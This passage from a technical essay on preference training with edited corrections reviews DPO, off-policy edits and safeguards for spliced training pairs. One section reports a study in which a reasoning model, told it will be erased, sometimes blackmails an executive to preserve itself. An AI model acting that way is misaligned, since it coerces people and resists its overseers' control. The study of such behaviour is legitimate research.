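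Even in descriptions of pictures, which are safer to splice, sentences depend on one another to some extent. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed invented objects from the second sentence of a description and let the model continue. Later sentences then contained fewer invented objects and more real ones. An ending kept from the original response may therefore include mistakes that the original error helped to cause. *Features as Rewards* (2026) also distinguishes corrections placed in the model's context before it continues, which affect the rest of the response, from corrections kept out of its context, which don't.

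### Learning the editor's style

A model won't learn much from one oddly worded correction, but it might from ten thousand by the same editor, because the editor's style then predicts which response was chosen.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found something similar with complete responses. They trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to be safer, using preference pairs from several sources. The trained models were easiest to trick into harmful answers when GPT-4o or another stronger model had written the chosen responses and the model in training had written the rejected ones. They were safest when the model in training had written both responses and a reward model had ranked them. The source of the pairs made little difference to results on general benchmarks.

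With GPT-4o's responses, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few updates, and a linear classifier could easily separate chosen from rejected responses. The researchers conclude that the models learned superficial differences. That seems plausible, but GPT-4o's responses were also less likely under the models being trained, which could have caused some of the harm. A light edit can introduce fewer stylistic differences than a complete response can.

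The same classifier could be used to check edits, but it might distinguish edited text from the original because the edits are real improvements. A cleaner test would have the editor paraphrase segments that were already right. If the classifier can pick out those paraphrases, the wording alone identifies the editor. Developers can also have the editor write both the chosen and the rejected responses, as in the TD-DPO experiments, so that the editor's style is a weak predictor of the label.

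### Corrections the model would hardly ever write

DPO rewards a change in the ratio between two probabilities. Raising a correction's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand adds 0.69 to the margin at $\beta = 0.1$, as much as raising it from one in a thousand to certainty would. The loss for the pair falls from 0.69 to 0.41, but the model still writes the correction only once in a thousand attempts.

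Even perfect training has a limit. Under the objective from which DPO derives, the best policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r_a - r_b)/\beta}$$

for two complete responses $a$ and $b$ with rewards $r_a$ and $r_b$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of 1 in reward multiplies the odds by about 22,000. If every alternative earns 0, a response with a probability of one in a million rises to about 2%, but one in a billion rises only to 0.002%.

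*P$^2$-DPO* (2026) goes further, saying that DPO cannot learn responses the reference model would never generate and that their gradient vanishes. This is true only in the limit, because a language model gives every token some probability and DPO initially gives every pair the same weight, however unlikely the chosen response is. In practice, the loss on a pair can become small long before the model's behaviour changes. The model's old mistakes may also survive. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports that a model's most common hallucinations remained dominant after training on off-policy pairs.

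A test on minimal corrections comes from Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*. GPT-4V revised the faulty sentences in a model's image descriptions, changing as little as possible. Preference training alone barely raised the probability of 200 heavily revised responses. The researchers' method, OPA-DPO, first applies supervised training to the revisions and to reference answers, then uses the resulting model as the starting point and reference model for preference training. These are the shares of responses with invented details on a benchmark called AMBER:

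| Training | 7-billion-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 31.8% |
| Supervised stage only | 23.2% | 21.4% |
| Preference training only | 22.6% | 27.5% |
| Both | 11.6% | 12.8% |

The two stages may work well together because the supervised stage makes the corrections more familiar to the model. But that stage also trains it on correct text, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity. After training, the smaller model's descriptions covered 47.9% of the objects in the pictures, down from 51.6%.

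Supervised training on unfamiliar text can also harm a model. In the intervention-training experiments described earlier, Yang and colleagues found that training the model to copy highly off-policy solutions made it less certain about its next tokens, while training on short replacement steps kept its certainty close to the original level.

Jiang and colleagues instead give more weight to unlikely edits. GPT-4 improves the rejected response by changing only its bad tokens, using the original chosen response as a guide. A changed token with probability $p$ gets a weight of $1 + \min(1/p, \delta)$, where $\delta$ is a cap, and unchanged tokens get a weight of 1. On the edited pairs, this weighting raised average accuracy from 63.4% to 65.1% on question answering and from 49.1% to 49.6% on mathematics. Setting the cap too high made results worse.

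### Foreign sentences in a model's reasoning

The most detailed comparison of on-policy and off-policy edits is in *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), which examines what reasoning models do after reading such edits. These models write out their reasoning before they answer. In the main scenario, a model acting as a company's AI assistant reads emails revealing that an executive plans to erase it and is having an affair. The model sometimes responds with blackmail. A second scenario concerns whistleblowing.

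The researchers inserted sentences that might deter this behaviour by expressing doubt, raising an ethical concern, pausing, questioning the plan, or considering consequences or alternatives. The sentences came from four sources:

- The researchers wrote them by hand.
- They took them from another model's reasoning.
- They took them from the same model's reasoning in a different context.
- They resampled the model at the point of insertion and kept candidates with the intended meaning.

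Only the resampled sentences are on-policy by the paper's definition. They reduced blackmail and whistleblowing by up to 100%, while the effects of the other three kinds clustered near zero. The main test used the five most influential positions in each piece of reasoning, and random positions gave a similar pattern.

A language model's continuation depends only on the text before it, so a handwritten sentence would have the same effect as a resampled one with the same words. The source matters because it affects which words are used. In one example, the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" follows a plain statement that only the executive can start the erasure. There is little to be unsure about, and the model carries on. In another, the resampled "However, that's speculative" follows a guess that someone else might have the passcode, and the model drops the idea. The preceding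 text differs between these examples, so they illustrate the explanation but don't test it.

Macar and colleagues also classified the immediate reaction, using 128 characters on either side of the insertion. The model could ignore the sentence, acknowledge it but keep to its course, or change its plan. They repeated the test on mathematics problems in an appendix. Each cell gives the shares for ignored, acknowledged and changed plan, in that order:

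| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1 / 9.7 / 64.2% | 25.7 / 3.8 / 70.5% | 24.2 / 25.9 / 49.9% |
| Handwritten | 24.5 / 10.7 / 64.7% | 14.0 / 7.5 / 78.5% | 9.2 / 26.2 / 64.7% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6 / 10.3 / 62.0% | 17.8 / 4.5 / 77.8% | 22.5 / 28.9 / 48.6% |
| Resampled in place | 11.4 / 21.1 / 67.4% | 7.1 / 5.5 / 87.4% | 32.3 / 12.6 / 55.1% |

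In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored about a quarter of the foreign sentences but only 11% of the resampled ones. Most of the difference is that it acknowledged resampled sentences more often, and it changed its plan only slightly more often in response to them. Foreign sentences changed the immediate plan more than 60% of the time but barely changed the final decision, so the model must often have returned to its original plan.

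In mathematics, the order was reversed, with the model ignoring resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. On a separate 0-to-5 scale, however, resampled sentences had the largest average effect (3.84, against 3.49 to 3.59 for the others), so the two measures of local effect conflict. Either way, the advantage of on-policy text in the blackmail scenario may not carry over to corrections like "42".

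Handwritten text can also be very effective when it names a specific action instead of expressing vague doubt. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) interrupted an agent's reasoning about a move on a grid with a sentence saying that its second choice was correct, then made it choose at once, with no time to recover. The agent switched to that move in every case where its confidence in its first choice was below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where its confidence was at least 95%.

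A model or agent that keeps generating after an edit may bring the deleted idea back. Macar and colleagues measure this as resilience. They resample from the sentence they want to remove and find the most similar sentence in the new text. If the similarity is above a threshold, they resample again from there. The resilience score is the number of rounds the idea survives. Statements about self-preservation usually disappeared within one to four rounds, and even removing them entirely had little effect on the decision. Planning statements had a larger effect when the researchers counted only continuations in which the idea never returned.

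Resilience matters for forked pairs because the model may repeat a false claim two sentences after an editor deletes it. The chosen response then contains the error that the edit was meant to remove.

All of these results describe behaviour at inference, with the model's parameters fixed. They don't show that a model learns less from handwritten edits, and a sentence that barely affects the model's output can still produce a large gradient in training. The results do matter for labels, because if developers judge an edit by sampling continuations, a good correction in unsuitable words may barely affect those continuations and so appear to have little value.

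### Letting a stronger model start the response

Strictly on-policy responses are only as good as the model that writes them. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tries a compromise in which a stronger model, usually the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, writes the first two to eight tokens of a response and the model in training writes the rest. The models produce five such responses to each prompt, and a reward model selects the best and the worst as a preference pair.

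They measure how well a response fits the policy with a consistency weight:

$$w(x,y)=\exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response and $v$ runs over every possible next token. The denominator is the average probability of a token sampled from the model at that point. After "7 × 6 =", the denominator is $0.73^2 + 0.27^2 = 0.61$, so "42" scores about 1.2 and "41" about 0.45. The exponential of the average logarithm is the geometric mean of the token scores, which is usually above 0.9 for on-policy responses and below 0.6 for off-policy ones.

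An average can hide a local fault. If the other tokens score about 1, the misplaced ending "60 + 41 = 101" lowers the weight of our 18-token response to 0.61, but it would lower the weight of a 500-token response only to 0.98. To check an edit, we should therefore measure the edited segment and the text just after it separately from the rest.

These are the results for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained with DPO. AlpacaEval is corrected for length:

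| Source of the responses | Average reward | Consistency weight | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model in training | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4% | 56.8% |
| Stronger model | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8% | 54.6% |
| Stronger model's opening, then model in training | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9% | 60.8% |
| Stronger model's response, rewritten by model in training | 0.151 | 0.68 | 68.4% | 56.9% |

A few foreign tokens produced most of the increase in reward and barely reduced consistency. In one example, the model declined to describe a specific event when it wrote the whole response, but told a detailed story when given the opening "A few years ago". The continuations also used a lower sampling temperature than the fully on-policy responses (0.6 against 0.8), but they still scored higher on AlpacaEval when both used 0.8 (70.6% against 68.4%).

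Rewriting did better with WPO, a variant of DPO that gives less weight to pairs with low consistency. With WPO, it beat continuation on AlpacaEval (75.7% to 73.1%) but lost on Arena-Hard (61.0% to 63.7%). Higher-quality text can make up for some mismatch if the loss accounts for that mismatch.

For a weakly trained model, the quality of the text may matter more than its familiarity. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with little training after its initial stage did clearly better on AlpacaEval when trained on pairs written by Qwen2.5 than on its own. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Qwen2.5's responses earning higher rewards and to the Mistral model's limited earlier training, which they say made the mismatch less harmful. Qwen2.5 also wrote both responses in each pair, so its style didn't reveal which one was preferred.

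InCo-DPO shows that a little off-policy text can be useful when the model writes an ending to match it. However, it doesn't test edits in the middle of a response, and its labels still cover everything the model wrote after the opening.

### Is some mismatch useful?

Models already recover well from many disruptions, so they may not need training text with rough transitions to learn to continue from their own mistakes. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the reasoning of nine open models on problems that all nine could solve. They inserted wrong steps, false facts, random characters and unrelated text, then sampled eight continuations. In most conditions, a majority of the continuations reached the right answer for nearly every problem.

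Recovering from noise could more than triple the length of the reasoning. Accuracy also fell when another model paraphrased the reasoning so far. The paraphrase kept the content but removed expressions of doubt such as "wait", which help models notice errors. An editor who tidies the style of a response may likewise remove something useful.

Preference training on the recovery pairs described earlier rewards the model for noticing an error as it continues, whereas training on the spliced pair rewards it for getting 42 and then using 41 without comment. A model that learns to do this will make more errors that it needs to recover from.

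### Has anyone trained on coherent and incoherent versions of the same edits?

No published experiment seems to train models on the same edits and vary only whether the response's ending contradicts or matches the edit. The closest experiments also change other things.

Peng and colleagues come closest with step pairs for image descriptions. Their model samples several candidates for the next sentence, and two object detectors check whether the objects mentioned are in the picture. In each pair, the rejected sentence mentions an invented object, and the chosen sentence is accurate and mentions at least one object already in the description. Results were worse when they also used accurate sentences that mentioned none of those objects. The model being trained generated both kinds of accurate sentence, so the difference can't be due to text from another writer. But the sentences also differed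 in content, and introducing a new object doesn't contradict anything already in the description.

In supervised training, broken reasoning can be very harmful. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,618 correct solutions and on damaged versions of them:

| Training text | Average over four mathematics benchmarks |
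|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Intact solutions | 66.3% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| A third of the steps shuffled | 62.3% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 44.5% |

One misplaced "41" may still do harm, even though the model tolerated a surprising number of wrong digits. Random digits don't consistently favor any one number, but training on spliced pairs systematically rewards the number that belonged to the error. Shuffling and replacing steps did far more damage than splicing one ending would.

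*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) found a similar harm from training on truncated reasoning. A web-browsing agent trained on a stronger model's full reasoning completed 41.5% of its tasks, compared with 33.6% for one trained without any reasoning. Cutting each passage of reasoning at 500 characters lowered the result to 31.0%, and cutting at 250 lowered it to 26.8%. Partial reasoning was worse than none, so missing information can't fully explain the drop.

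### Safeguards

The most natural safeguard is to let the editor change nearby text, as CH-Wang and colleagues did. They also used edit distance to identify sequences in which one step made several edits or changed separate places, then discarded and regenerated them. They still warn that intermediate versions may be inconsistent in style or goals.

An edit-distance limit catches an editor who rewrites too much, but it doesn't measure coherence. The spliced arithmetic pair would pass easily because only one token differs. A coherent repair changes "41" to "42" in two places and "101" to "102", so a rule against separate changes would reject it. A better approach would allow any change that the edit requires and use the ending's probability to look for places the editor missed.

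Regenerating or masking the ending deals with the contradiction, but neither helps if the edit itself is in a foreign style or is very unlikely under the model, so edits still need to be checked for both problems.

Developers can also regenerate the ending and use it to judge the edit, without training the model on it. *It Takes 8 Tokens* (2026) does this in reinforcement learning. Another model inserts eight tokens near the start of a solution, the model being trained finishes the solution, and a program checks the answer. Only the inserted tokens receive credit. Before any training, such insertions raised the share of hard problems solved at least once in eight attempts from 18.1% to 23.2%. The regenerated ending is coherent, but a single result is still a noisy label for the inserted tokens.
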